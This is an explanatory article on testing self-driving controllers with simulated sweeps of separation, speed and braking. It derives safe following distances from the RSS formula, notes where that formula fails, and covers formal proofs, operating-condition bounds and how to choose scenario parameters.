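# Testing the safety invariants of a self-driving controller by sweeping separation, speed and acceleration in simulation

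## What is tested, and what a sweep consists of

A self-driving vehicle's controller is the software that decides how hard to accelerate, brake and steer. One way to test whether it keeps the vehicle safe in traffic is a parameter sweep. Engineers define a safety invariant, a condition the vehicle must never break, such as always having room to stop behind the car ahead. Then they run the controller in simulation, often thousands of times, with a different starting gap, speed or rate of braking each time, and plot where the condition holds and where it fails.

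The simplest controller of this kind is adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the vehicle's own speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. Its output is an acceleration, which is negative for braking. Engineers call the controlled vehicle the ego vehicle and the one directly ahead in its lane the lead vehicle. The separation, or gap, is the distance from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the lead vehicle. More capable controllers also track lane markings and vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and they control steering as well as acceleration. European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to list every variable the system senses or controls, with the working range of each.

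### The controller alone, or the whole driving system

*MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving systems module by module, divides the usual design into four parts. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, and prediction estimates where those objects will move. Planning picks a path for the ego vehicle, and control converts the path into steering and acceleration commands. "Controller" here means the parts that come after perception, which are prediction (if the system has it), planning and control.

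A tester can give the controller the true position and speed of every other vehicle, with no sensors involved, or generate artificial sensor data and leave the full software to work out where the other vehicles are. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes both approaches. To try out racing between several cars, the team ran several copies of its software and passed each car's state to the others as "virtual detection". To test perception and localisation, it built simulated lidar, radar and cameras to match the real car. The second approach requires more from the simulator. According to *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025), traffic and dynamics simulators are enough for planning and control, but a full-stack test needs sensor frames that are good enough for perception and can be rendered in real time.

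The possible causes of a collision depend on whether the sweep tests the controller alone or the whole system. If a controller given perfect information hits the car ahead, either it made a bad decision or the crash was unavoidable. In a test of the whole system, the cause may also be a late detection or a wrong speed estimate. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that tests of single components miss the interactions between perception, planning and control.

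Perfect knowledge can also make a controller look safer than it is. In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) tested the cruise-control model of SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on a series of lane changes by another car. It had the fewest collisions of the five driver models they compared. They did not count this as a success, because the simulated ego vehicle reacted to a lane change the instant it began, however slowly the other car was drifting across, which no real vehicle could do.

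Both kinds of test are common. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a literature review, counts 37 studies of full driving systems, 14 of path or motion planning and 10 of adaptive cruise control. In the practitioner survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), three quarters of respondents with multi-module systems test modules separately. Of those who do, 70% test perception and 65% planning, but only about 27% test control.

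### Safety invariants

A safety invariant is a condition on the vehicles' state, meaning their positions, speeds and accelerations at one time step, that must hold at every step of a run. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2022) expresses this using a physical quantity ω, such as the distance between two vehicles, and a threshold τ. The run is safe if ω ≥ τ at every step, or equivalently, if the smallest value of ω in the run is at least τ.

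Three simple examples use real figures from UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) Regulation No. 157. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed.

- Enough separation: at 60 km/h a car must keep a gap of at least 1.6 seconds' travel, or 26.7 m. At 10 km/h the minimum is 3.1 m.
- Speed under a limit: the system may not operate above 130 km/h.
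- Braking within limits: any demand for more than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, so a tester can require that braking stays at or below that figure unless a collision is imminent.

Of these, only the speed cap is an invariant as written in the regulation. The rule on following distance allows the gap to shrink temporarily when another car cuts in, but the system must restore it at the next opportunity, without harsh braking. A test that applied the 26.7 m minimum at every time step would fail any controller when a car cut in 15 m ahead. The condition therefore needs an exception for cut-ins or a lower threshold. Li and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1 m, which in effect requires only that the vehicles not touch.

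Unlike an average score, an invariant fails if it is violated even once. Alms and colleagues simulate 60 seconds of driving in steps of a hundredth of a second, so each run has about 6,000 states. If the gap falls to zero in any one of them, the vehicle has crashed, even if the gap averages 30 m over the run.

Averages over many runs have a similar weakness. In the same study, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the SUMO model collided in 3.33% of runs, and the regulation's model of a competent and careful human driver collided in 25.46%. Such percentages are useful for ranking models on the same set of runs, but they depend on which runs are in the set. If more runs start with the other car far ahead, the percentages fall even though the models are unchanged. The percentages also don't show which speeds and gaps led to the crashes.

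A parked car satisfies all three of the example invariants above, so they can't detect a car that stops when it should be driving. Li and colleagues found that LAV, the driving system they were testing, sometimes halted in the middle of the road for no reason, once in 3,000 runs of one situation and 26 times in 3,000 runs of another. They noticed because the distance to the other road user had become absurdly large, which would count as an excellent result under a distance invariant. A separation test therefore also needs a measure of progress, such as route completion, which is the share of the journey that the vehicle finishes and is on their list of common requirements.

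### From a sentence to a test case

A tester needs a traffic situation in which to test an invariant. The usual way of describing such situations came out of PEGASUS, a German government-funded project on testing automated driving. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, who had discussions with project members, define three levels of description in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) and describe one car-following case at each level.

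The top level is the functional scenario, which describes a situation in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". Safety experts can discuss and vary a sentence like this, but a computer cannot execute it.

The logical scenario replaces the verbal description with parameters, each with a range of values. These include the width of the lanes, the radius of the curve, and the positions of the two vehicles along the lane. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's. Engineers can also specify how often each value occurs in reality and how parameters are related, as when lane width varies with curve radius. Menzel and colleagues shortened the example to save space, and a fuller one might also specify the truck's dimensions, weight and engine power.

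A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, such as a lane width of 3.5 m, a radius of 800 m, the car at 100 m and the truck at 150 m. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, and only the concrete ones can be run. To become a test case, a concrete scenario also needs a statement of what the vehicle should do, which the invariant provides.

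Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, count four levels of scenario: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. The abstract level describes the situation formally but does not yet give it parameters. The logical and concrete levels matter most for a sweep, because the logical scenario defines the parameter space to explore and each run is a concrete scenario at one point in that space.

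### Three traffic situations

UNECE names three situations in which a lane keeping system may not be able to avoid a collision, and most work on separation uses at least one of them.

In the first scenario, the lead vehicle brakes. The main parameters are the two speeds, the initial gap, how hard the lead vehicle brakes and how quickly the braking builds up. The ego vehicle has had time to set its gap, so this is the fairest test of whether it normally follows at a sensible distance.

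The second is the cut-in, in which a vehicle from the next lane moves in just ahead of the ego vehicle. Its sideways speed also matters, because it determines how much warning there is. In the version Alms and colleagues simulated, the other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps a constant speed. The other vehicle sets the gap, which may already be too short when the controller first has to respond.

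In the third scenario, the cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a stopped vehicle beyond it. The distance between those two vehicles is an added parameter. When the lead vehicle leaves, the separation grows because the nearest vehicle in the lane is now further away, but the situation becomes more dangerous because the closing speed rises from roughly zero to the ego vehicle's full speed. Suppose that the stopped vehicle is 30 m ahead and the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h. The gap is still above the 26.7 m minimum, but the ego vehicle needs about 36 m to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², figures that UNECE uses in one of its driver models. A good separation invariant therefore has to account for both vehicles' speeds and braking.

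### The steps of a sweep

The study by Alms and colleagues is a convenient example because it is small and involves no sensors. Like other sweeps, it has six steps.

1. State the invariant. Theirs is that the vehicles do not collide.
2. Choose the parameters and their ranges. They varied the ego vehicle's speed from 20 to 130 km/h, the other car's speed from 10 to 120 km/h, its sideways speed from 0.1 to 3 m/s and the initial offset between the two from 0 to 60 m. Everything else stayed fixed, including the width of the lane and the ego vehicle's maximum braking of 6 m/s².
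3. Sample. The ranges hold endless combinations, so the tester picks a finite set, whether on a regular grid, at random or by a search for trouble.
4. Run each one. At every time step the simulator takes the current state, collects an action from the controller and from each other vehicle, and computes the next state.
5. Score each run. The basic score is the worst value of the quantity in the invariant. Alms and colleagues instead sorted their runs by outcome: no crash, a rear-end or side collision, or a lane change so slow that the other car ended up behind the ego vehicle.
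6. Map the result. They fixed the two forward speeds, put the initial offset on one axis and the sideways speed on the other, and marked every point with its outcome.

The map distinguishes a sweep from a collection of passed and failed tests because it shows an engineer which combinations to worry about. It is easy to misread when there are more parameters than axes. Li and colleagues used a fitted approximation of their simulation results to map a cut-in on 20-by-20 grids, two parameters at a time. They counted a cell as safe only if it was safe for every value of the remaining parameters. The grid for the two distances in their scenario, the initial one and the one at which the other car starts to move, had no safe cells. Safety also depended on the other car's speed, which was not on either axis.

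### Why in simulation

One reason to run a sweep in simulation is the number of runs it needs. Four parameters with ten values each make 10,000 runs. At a minute each, these would take almost seven days of continuous driving with real cars, plus the time to return the cars to their starting positions. Many of the interesting runs also end in a crash. A simulator can repeat a run exactly, which is hard to do with real cars and drivers.

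Ordinary road driving is no substitute for a sweep, because dangerous combinations occur too rarely. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) recount the "approval trap" argument that proving by road driving that an automated vehicle is safer than a human driver would take billions of test kilometres. Menzel and colleagues had already ruled out distance-based validation for the higher levels of automation because of its cost.

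Engineers still run track and road tests alongside simulations, partly because a simulator may model the vehicle incorrectly. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) describes the PEGASUS process, in which engineers test regular scenarios continuously in simulation and take the critical ones to test courses. Some methods combine real and simulated testing, such as vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which connects real hardware to a simulated environment. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to support their case with simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and to show that their virtual tools are credible.

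## Deriving the safe separation from speed and braking

To account for both vehicles' speeds and braking, engineers calculate a separation invariant from each vehicle's stopping distance. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight, level road when the lead vehicle brakes without warning.

### Building up the distance

A vehicle that slows from speed v at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). If both vehicles start at 20 m/s, a lead vehicle that makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s² travels 25 m, and an ego vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² travels 50 m. The ego vehicle would therefore need a gap of 25 m even if both began to brake at the same instant.

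In practice the ego vehicle starts braking later, because its sensors and software take time to detect that the vehicle ahead is braking and its own brakes take time to act. With a response time of 1 second, it covers another 20 m before it begins to slow, so the required gap rises to 45 m.

The ego vehicle may also be speeding up when the lead vehicle brakes. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole 1 s response time, it travels 1 m further before braking. It also starts braking from 22 m/s instead of 20 m/s, which increases its braking distance from 50 m to 60.5 m. The required gap is then 56.5 m.

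Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put this calculation into a general formula. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and the formula is part of their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for safe driving. The minimum safe separation is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

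or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The speeds of the ego vehicle (at the rear) and the lead vehicle (at the front) are v_r and v_f, ρ is the response time, and a is the ego vehicle's greatest acceleration during it. The two braking rates are easy to misread. The weakest braking that the rules accept from the ego vehicle is b_min, and the hardest braking they expect from the lead vehicle is b_max. For the two vehicles at 20 m/s, the four terms are 20, 1, 60.5 and 25 m, and the result is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

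Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the parameter values to regulators, and published suggestions differ widely. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which documents an open-source RSS library, proposes the same response time and braking rates as in the example but an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², which gives a safe separation of 65.8 m at 20 m/s. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes values that give only 34.1 m, mainly because the response time is 0.3 seconds. A German rule of thumb is to keep a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h, which is 36 m at this speed.

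The lead vehicle's maximum braking is hard to determine. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and using that figure for b_max would raise the safe separation in the example from 56.5 m to 64.8 m. Response time also has a large effect, with each extra tenth of a second adding about 3.3 m. This matters for designs like those in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), where computers outside the vehicle do some of the computation and any network delay lengthens the response time.

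### One distance for all controllers, another for a single controller

At 20 m/s, a controller that holds its speed for a 0.5-second response time and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels 10 m while responding and 33.3 m while braking. A lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s² from the same speed travels 25 m, so this controller needs a gap of 18.3 m, about a third of the RSS distance.

The difference of 38.2 m has three sources. Holding speed during the response time saves 11.5 m, responding in half the time saves 10 m, and braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 saves 16.7 m.

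Both distances are correct, but they cover different sets of behaviour. A gap of 56.5 m prevents a collision for any ego vehicle that accelerates at 2 m/s² or less, responds within a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The 18.3 m gap applies to a single controller, and only while it performs as described. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 5 m/s², it needs 25 m and would hit the lead vehicle from 18.3 m.

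Intel considered shortening the RSS distance when the ego vehicle does not plan to accelerate, but decided against it. The safety check would need information about every acceleration, including unintended ones such as picking up speed on a slope. And if RSS became a regulation, a vehicle would have to keep the full distance whatever it planned to do.

A tester has to choose which distance to use as the invariant. Suppose this particular controller starts a run 30 m behind the lead vehicle. It violates the RSS condition, but it will not crash as long as the lead vehicle keeps to its braking limit. Failing the run is correct if the controller is supposed to obey RSS, but misleading if the aim is to find crashes. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, addresses the same problem. It explains that RSS distances are cautious because they allow for response time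 and assume weak braking. Its own distance check uses the hardest braking each vehicle can achieve.

The shorter distance must also be recalculated more often. For example, a software update that slows the controller's response from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds adds 4 m to the 18.3 m. The RSS distance stays valid because 0.7 seconds is still within its limit of one second.

### Where comparing stopping points fails

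The calculations so far compare the places where the two vehicles come to rest. That comparison can miss a collision on the way there.

If the controller stays the same but the lead vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s², the lead vehicle takes 50 m to stop. The ego vehicle travels 10 m while responding and 33.3 m while braking, or 43.3 m in all. The required gap comes out as 43.3 − 50 = −6.7 m, as if the vehicles could start bumper to bumper.

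During the half-second response time, the lead vehicle slows from 20 to 18 m/s while the ego vehicle continues at 20 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 0.5 m. The ego vehicle then brakes harder than the lead vehicle, but the gap shrinks by another 1 m in the second it takes for their speeds to match at 14 m/s. The gap then widens until both vehicles stop, ending 6.7 m larger than it started. The ego vehicle therefore needs a starting gap of more than 1.5 m. With a gap of 1 m, it would hit the lead vehicle after about 0.8 seconds, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the lead vehicle's.

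Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, identified this problem when they modelled the RSS formula in simulation. Their correction also calculates how far the gap has shrunk when the two speeds become equal, and takes the larger of the two distances. For the same controller at 20 m/s, the results are:

| Lead vehicle's braking | Gap from comparing stopping points | Gap needed to avoid contact |
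|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m | 18.3 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 5 m/s² | 3.3 m | 3.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | −6.7 m | 1.5 m |

An engineer can tell from a negative distance that there is a mistake. The error at 5 m/s² is harder to spot, because 3.3 m looks reasonable but is about 0.4 m too short.

The original RSS proof avoids the problem by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max, an assumption Hasuo calls crucial. If the lead vehicle brakes harder, the ego vehicle is faster from just after their speeds match until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and checking those two moments is enough. The formula goes wrong when the ego vehicle has better brakes than the lead vehicle. *ScenePilot* therefore separately requires that the gap never become negative while both vehicles brake.

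### A condition that stays true

The natural invariant that the vehicles are not touching does not ensure that they can avoid a collision a moment later. An ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 1 m behind a stationary car, satisfies this invariant but hits the car a twentieth of a second later, and no controller could prevent the collision from that state.

A more useful condition is that the ego vehicle would stop behind the lead vehicle's stopping point if, from now on, the ego vehicle braked at b_min and the lead vehicle braked at b_max.

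This condition lasts because a vehicle's stopping point doesn't move while it brakes at a constant rate. Suppose the two vehicles are slightly more than 25 m apart, both travelling at 20 m/s and already braking, the ego vehicle at 4 m/s² and the lead vehicle at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle will stop 50 m from its present position, and the lead vehicle 25 m from its own. After one second, the ego vehicle has travelled 18 m and slowed to 16 m/s, so it needs another 32 m to stop, which still totals 50 m. The lead vehicle has travelled 16 m and slowed to 12 m/s, so it needs another 9 m, which still totals 25 m. The gap has shrunk by 2 m, but both vehicles will stop in the same places as before.

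Other permitted behaviour widens the gap between the stopping points, because the ego vehicle stops in a shorter distance if it brakes harder than 4 m/s², and the lead vehicle stops farther ahead if it brakes less than 8 m/s². Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020), in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, prove a more general version that does not require constant braking. If a vehicle's braking distance fits into the free space ahead, and nothing ahead moves towards it, the braking distance will continue to fit for as long as the vehicle brakes.

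The condition also rules out contact. To hit the lead vehicle from behind, the ego vehicle would have to reach the same place at a higher speed. Because its braking is also weaker, it would then stop beyond the lead vehicle, which contradicts the condition. This argument fails if the ego vehicle has the stronger brakes, which is why the stopping-point comparison did not detect the collision above.

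While the ego vehicle is not braking, its stopping point moves forward. The controller therefore has to keep enough room for one more response time, and the terms with ρ in the RSS formula provide that room. Suppose the two vehicles start 56.5 m apart and both behave as badly as the rules permit for one second. The ego vehicle speeds up to 22 m/s and travels 21 m, while the lead vehicle slows to 12 m/s and travels 16 m, which leaves a gap of 51.5 m. The ego vehicle now needs 60.5 m to stop, which is exactly the 51.5 m gap plus the 9 m that the lead vehicle will still cover.

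The states that satisfy such a condition form a forward-invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside, whatever the lead vehicle does within its limits. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) uses such a set to prove safety by showing that the system starts inside the set, that one cycle of control and motion never takes it outside, and that no state inside the set breaks the safety requirement. By induction, the requirement then holds after any number of cycles.

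Whether a set is forward-invariant depends on the controller. A controller that ignores the stopping-point condition and keeps accelerating will take the car out of the set, even if the car starts far inside it.

In *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, Chou, Gibson and colleagues (2021) calculated a safe set for FollowerStopper, a real controller that adjusts a car's speed to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. They described each state by the gap, the difference in speed and the ego vehicle's speed, and treated the lead vehicle as an opponent trying to cause a crash. Every state in their data from more than 1,100 miles of human driving fell inside the safe set.

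In simulation, however, FollowerStopper followed much more closely than the human driver, at about 5 m in low-speed traffic and with a short gap at high speed too. Its first safe set excluded collisions but not close following, because the original safety requirement didn't cover it. Chou and colleagues then defined safety by time headway, the separation divided by the ego vehicle's speed. FollowerStopper failed this test, and they redesigned it. When a controller is too complex for engineers to calculate its safe set, they can estimate one from simulated runs.

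### Proof and testing compared

A sweep checks only the points it samples, however many runs it contains. A proof can cover every point because it treats the speeds, the gap and the braking limits as symbols rather than numbers.

Such proofs usually use a hybrid model, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) builds one for RSS. At each decision, the model checks whether the gap is at least the safe distance. If it is, both vehicles may have any acceleration within their limits. If not, the ego vehicle must brake at b_min or harder. The vehicles then move according to differential equations until the next decision, and the cycle repeats any number of times.

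Strauss and Mitsch proved that no sequence of these choices leads to a collision, and checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The proof holds for every positive response time and acceleration limit and for every pair of braking limits with b_min below b_max. They also proved that the RSS distance is the shortest safe separation, because some permitted sequence of choices ends in a crash from any smaller one.

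Formal proof can also expose errors that a test would miss. Selvaraj and colleagues modelled a safety controller that checks each acceleration request and overrides the dangerous ones. When a car braked to a halt partway through a control cycle, an early formula for one version accepted requests that could take the car past its stopping limit during that cycle. When they changed the model to check safety only at the end of a full cycle, the faulty controller could be proved safe. A simulation that records states only at the end of each control cycle could miss the same violation.

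*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car on a motorway will not collide with another car ahead of it or behind it in the same lane. The response time and braking force may vary within fixed bounds during the trip. The proof covers trips of any length, whereas a simulated run has to end. It has to exclude starting states from which a crash is unavoidable.

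Prebet and colleagues then examined two neural networks they had trained to control the car. They used the proof to derive a test for whether an action is safe in a given state, then searched mathematically for states in which a network chose an unsafe action. They found such states for both networks. In the simulator's default environment, the unsafe actions led to 538 crashes for one network and 4,852 for the other.

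The written specification also does not match the simulator that came with it. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, it lowers a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The proof does not apply to that car because the proved model does not include this behaviour.

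The main advantage of a sweep over a proof is that it runs the actual software. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) proved that a simplified model of the control component in Autoware, an open-source driving system, reaches its target points and stays close to the planned path. Ishii then ran the real component in two simulators to check whether its behaviour stayed within the model's assumptions. The real component reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The proof covers only path following, so it gives no guarantee about the gap to another vehicle.

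Proving a whole driving system safe is much harder. According to Hasuo, a real controller contains numerical optimisation and machine learning, which are difficult to reason about, and a complete proof would need a separate RSS rule for every type of traffic situation. Hasuo suggests letting the complex controller drive while a simple monitor checks the RSS condition. When the condition is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over and brakes. Engineers then need to prove only the monitor and the simple controller correct, but the guarantee covers only situations for which they have written a rule.

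### What the proofs assume

The guarantee of a safe following distance depends on several conditions:

- The ego vehicle knows the gap and both speeds accurately.
- It responds within ρ, accelerates at no more than a until then, and afterwards brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.
- The lead vehicle never slows faster than b_max and never rolls backwards.
- The vehicles start at a safe separation. If another car cuts in too close, they do not.

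Some of these limits concern how drivers should behave, not what is physically possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe b_max as a bound on reasonable behaviour, and under their rules a driver who exceeds it in a dangerous situation becomes responsible for any accident. RSS is meant to keep the ego vehicle from ever causing a collision, though the vehicle may still be involved in one.

Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are only as valid as their models, which also simplify the vehicle. For example, they assume that the car carries out each acceleration command exactly, but real cars have delays and disturbances.

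### The objection from slopes, ice and uncertain brakes

Koopman and colleagues object that real conditions vary too much for any single set of limits. Intel funded their study and employed one of them, Weast. How hard a vehicle can brake depends on tyre grip, slope and curvature. Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill road, and turning uses some of the grip that would otherwise be available for stopping. If a descent takes 1 m/s² off the braking of both vehicles in the 20 m/s example, the RSS distance rises from 56.5 m to 73 m.

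The braking ability of each vehicle is also uncertain. The lead vehicle may have better brakes or tyres than expected, and the ego vehicle's brakes may be wet, worn or overheated. The two vehicles can also have different grip on the same stretch of road. In snow, for example, the lead vehicle may brake on a cleared wheel track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

If an engineer assumes the worst on every point, the safe distances become impractically long. Koopman and colleagues calculate that at 25 m/s (90 km/h), an ego vehicle on ice behind a lead vehicle on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre. Other drivers would not tolerate such a gap on a dry summer day.

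Even a very large gap does not always prevent a collision. Koopman and colleagues imagine a steep valley with ice near the bottom. The lead vehicle slides down one side and partway up the other, then slides back. The ego vehicle starts down on dry road, reaches the ice and cannot stop, and the two collide at the bottom. A falling boulder could also stop the lead vehicle faster than any brakes could.

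Koopman and colleagues bound the parameters by the operating conditions. An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. They divide it into many smaller "micro-ODDs", such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, each with its own limits on braking. Engineers can then calculate the worst case within each micro-ODD and prove a following distance safe for it. The vehicle therefore keeps a shorter gap on dry roads than on ice.

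*VLM-CASE* (2026) applies a similar idea continuously. It sets the ego vehicle's assumed braking to the road's friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration, up to the limit of the brakes, and adds distance when visibility is poor. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the ego vehicle can brake at only about 2.9 m/s², and the safe separation in the example increases from 56.5 m to about 78 m, before any distance is added for poor visibility.

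Bounding the parameters in this way restores the proof only if the vehicle has identified the conditions correctly. Koopman and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that the approach is still an improvement, because it separates what engineers can prove from what the vehicle has to estimate. A vehicle can also switch to more cautious limits before conditions change, for example ahead of a bridge in near-freezing weather. Micro-ODDs also help with testing, since the calculated worst case in each one gives engineers a specific test to run in simulation or on a track.

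## Choosing the parameters, their ranges and the sampling pattern

The parameters in the stopping-distance formula are natural candidates for a sweep, and a simulator offers many more. Each describes the traffic situation, the controller's limits, or the state of the vehicle and road. A tester should keep these three groups separate, because a failed run means something different in each.

### What each setting tests

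The traffic settings are the initial separation, the two speeds and the lead vehicle's braking. Varying them shows which situations a finished controller can handle. When the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the controller in the earlier example needs a gap of 18.3 m at 20 m/s and 33.8 m at 30 m/s. If it crashes at 30 m/s from a gap longer than 33.8 m under the same braking, the software is not behaving as its designers described.

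The controller's limits are the time headway it tries to keep, its maximum acceleration, and its comfortable and emergency braking rates. Changing any of these creates a different controller, so sweeping them helps engineers choose a design. At 20 m/s, a headway of 1 second puts the ego vehicle 20 m behind the lead vehicle, which is enough for the emergency stop above, but a headway of 0.8 seconds leaves 16 m, which is too short. A controller that never braked harder than a comfortable 3 m/s² would need 51.7 m.

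To compare two designs fairly, a tester runs both in the same situations. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) does this for a truck blocking a T-junction. Its 1,880 simulations varied ego speed, road friction and time to collision (the separation divided by the closing speed). A design that could steer around the truck avoided a collision in 81% of cases. Its mean impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for a design that could only brake.

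Delay, friction and slope are properties of the vehicle and the road that the controller cannot change. Varying them tests how well the design tolerates worse conditions, but a sweep that lowers friction for both vehicles at once can make a lead-braking test easier. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, neither vehicle can brake harder than about 4.9 m/s². The gap that the example controller needs at 20 m/s then falls from 18.3 m to 10 m, because the lead vehicle can no longer brake harder than the ego vehicle. If only the ego vehicle is on the slippery surface, the gap rises to 25.8 m.

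Settings from different groups also interact. A car that has been following steadily begins the test at the gap its headway setting produces. If the tester instead places it 10 m behind the lead vehicle at 20 m/s, with a headway setting of 2 seconds, the controller will start braking to open a 40 m gap before the lead vehicle does anything. The run will then test recovery from a close start, not normal following.

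### Describing traffic with few numbers

Any part of a logical scenario that isn't parameterized stays the same in every run. Adding parameters makes the traffic more realistic but increases the computation the sweep needs.

Even simple traffic takes many parameters to describe completely. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes car following by the initial gap, the two initial speeds and one action of the lead vehicle for every time step. A ten-second run in steps of 0.1 seconds would have 103 parameters. Replacing the 100 actions with a single braking rate leaves four parameters.

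Reducing a scenario to a few parameters can change the results. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, note that UN Regulation No. 157 gives no reasons for the parameters in its three scenarios. To see whether the choice matters, they took cut-ins, cut-outs and braking lead vehicles from drone recordings of German motorways. They simulated each case with the other vehicles' recorded movements, then again with a simplified version built from a few parameters. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so they repeated every case at ten initial headways from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

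De Gelder and Op den Camp found that the simplification significantly affected which runs failed. The size of the effect depended on the scenario, on which of four driver models controlled the ego vehicle, and on whether a failure meant a collision or only a close call. For example, the regulation's version of a cut-in assumes that the other car holds its speed. If the real driver braked while changing lanes, the simplified car is easier to avoid, and the sweep can miss a crash that happens in the recorded version. They also tried alternatives, such as giving the other car a constant acceleration or braking rate, and some came closer to the results with recorded traffic. A tester can make the same comparison on a few hundred recorded cases before running a large sweep.

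### Setting the ranges

Some ranges follow from the operational design domain. A lane keeping system that may not operate above 130 km/h does not need tests at 160 km/h. Friction needs a wider range than the domain covers, because a car can reach a patch of ice before it detects that it has left its permitted conditions.

Physical limits rule out some values. The initial gap must be positive, a car in traffic does not drive backwards, and no car can brake harder than its tyres and brakes allow. The remaining space is still large, so testers often narrow it by judgement. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019), for instance, uses representative values as limits to exclude combinations of no interest.

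Recorded traffic shows which values occur on real roads, but the range depends on how the recordings were selected. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses almost 18 million cases of a braking lead vehicle from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. The cars send a report only when their assistance systems detect a critical situation, so the data leave out ordinary braking. The drone recordings have the opposite bias, since they contain ordinary motorway driving and no near-collisions. A tester who took the shortest gap in those recordings as the lower limit would have excluded most of the crashes.

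Regulations, expert knowledge and accident records can fill some of the gaps. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists all three as common sources for test scenarios.

### Impossible and trivial combinations

Ranges that are sensible on their own can produce useless cases when combined. If both speeds vary independently and evenly from 10 to 30 m/s, the lead vehicle starts out faster in half of the runs. In a cut-in at constant speed, the gap then only grows and the controller doesn't need to respond. Other combinations are impossible, such as a lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s² on ice.

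These parameters depend on one another in real traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues found that headways in their data tended to be shorter at higher speeds. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that traffic is usually lighter at night and that fog may be confined to certain regions or seasons. Multiplying the separate probabilities of fog, night and dense traffic therefore gives the wrong probability for all three together. Not every pair of parameters has to be modelled jointly. In the fleet data behind an example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the depth and offset of a vehicle's intrusion have a correlation of 0.24, while the intruder's orientation and the host vehicle's speed have a correlation of −0.01.

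The easiest remedy is to choose parameters that already account for the link between these quantities. A tester can vary the time headway instead of the gap, and multiply it by the speed to get a gap that suits each run. The tester can also set the lead vehicle's speed relative to the ego vehicle's, and its braking as a share of the available grip.

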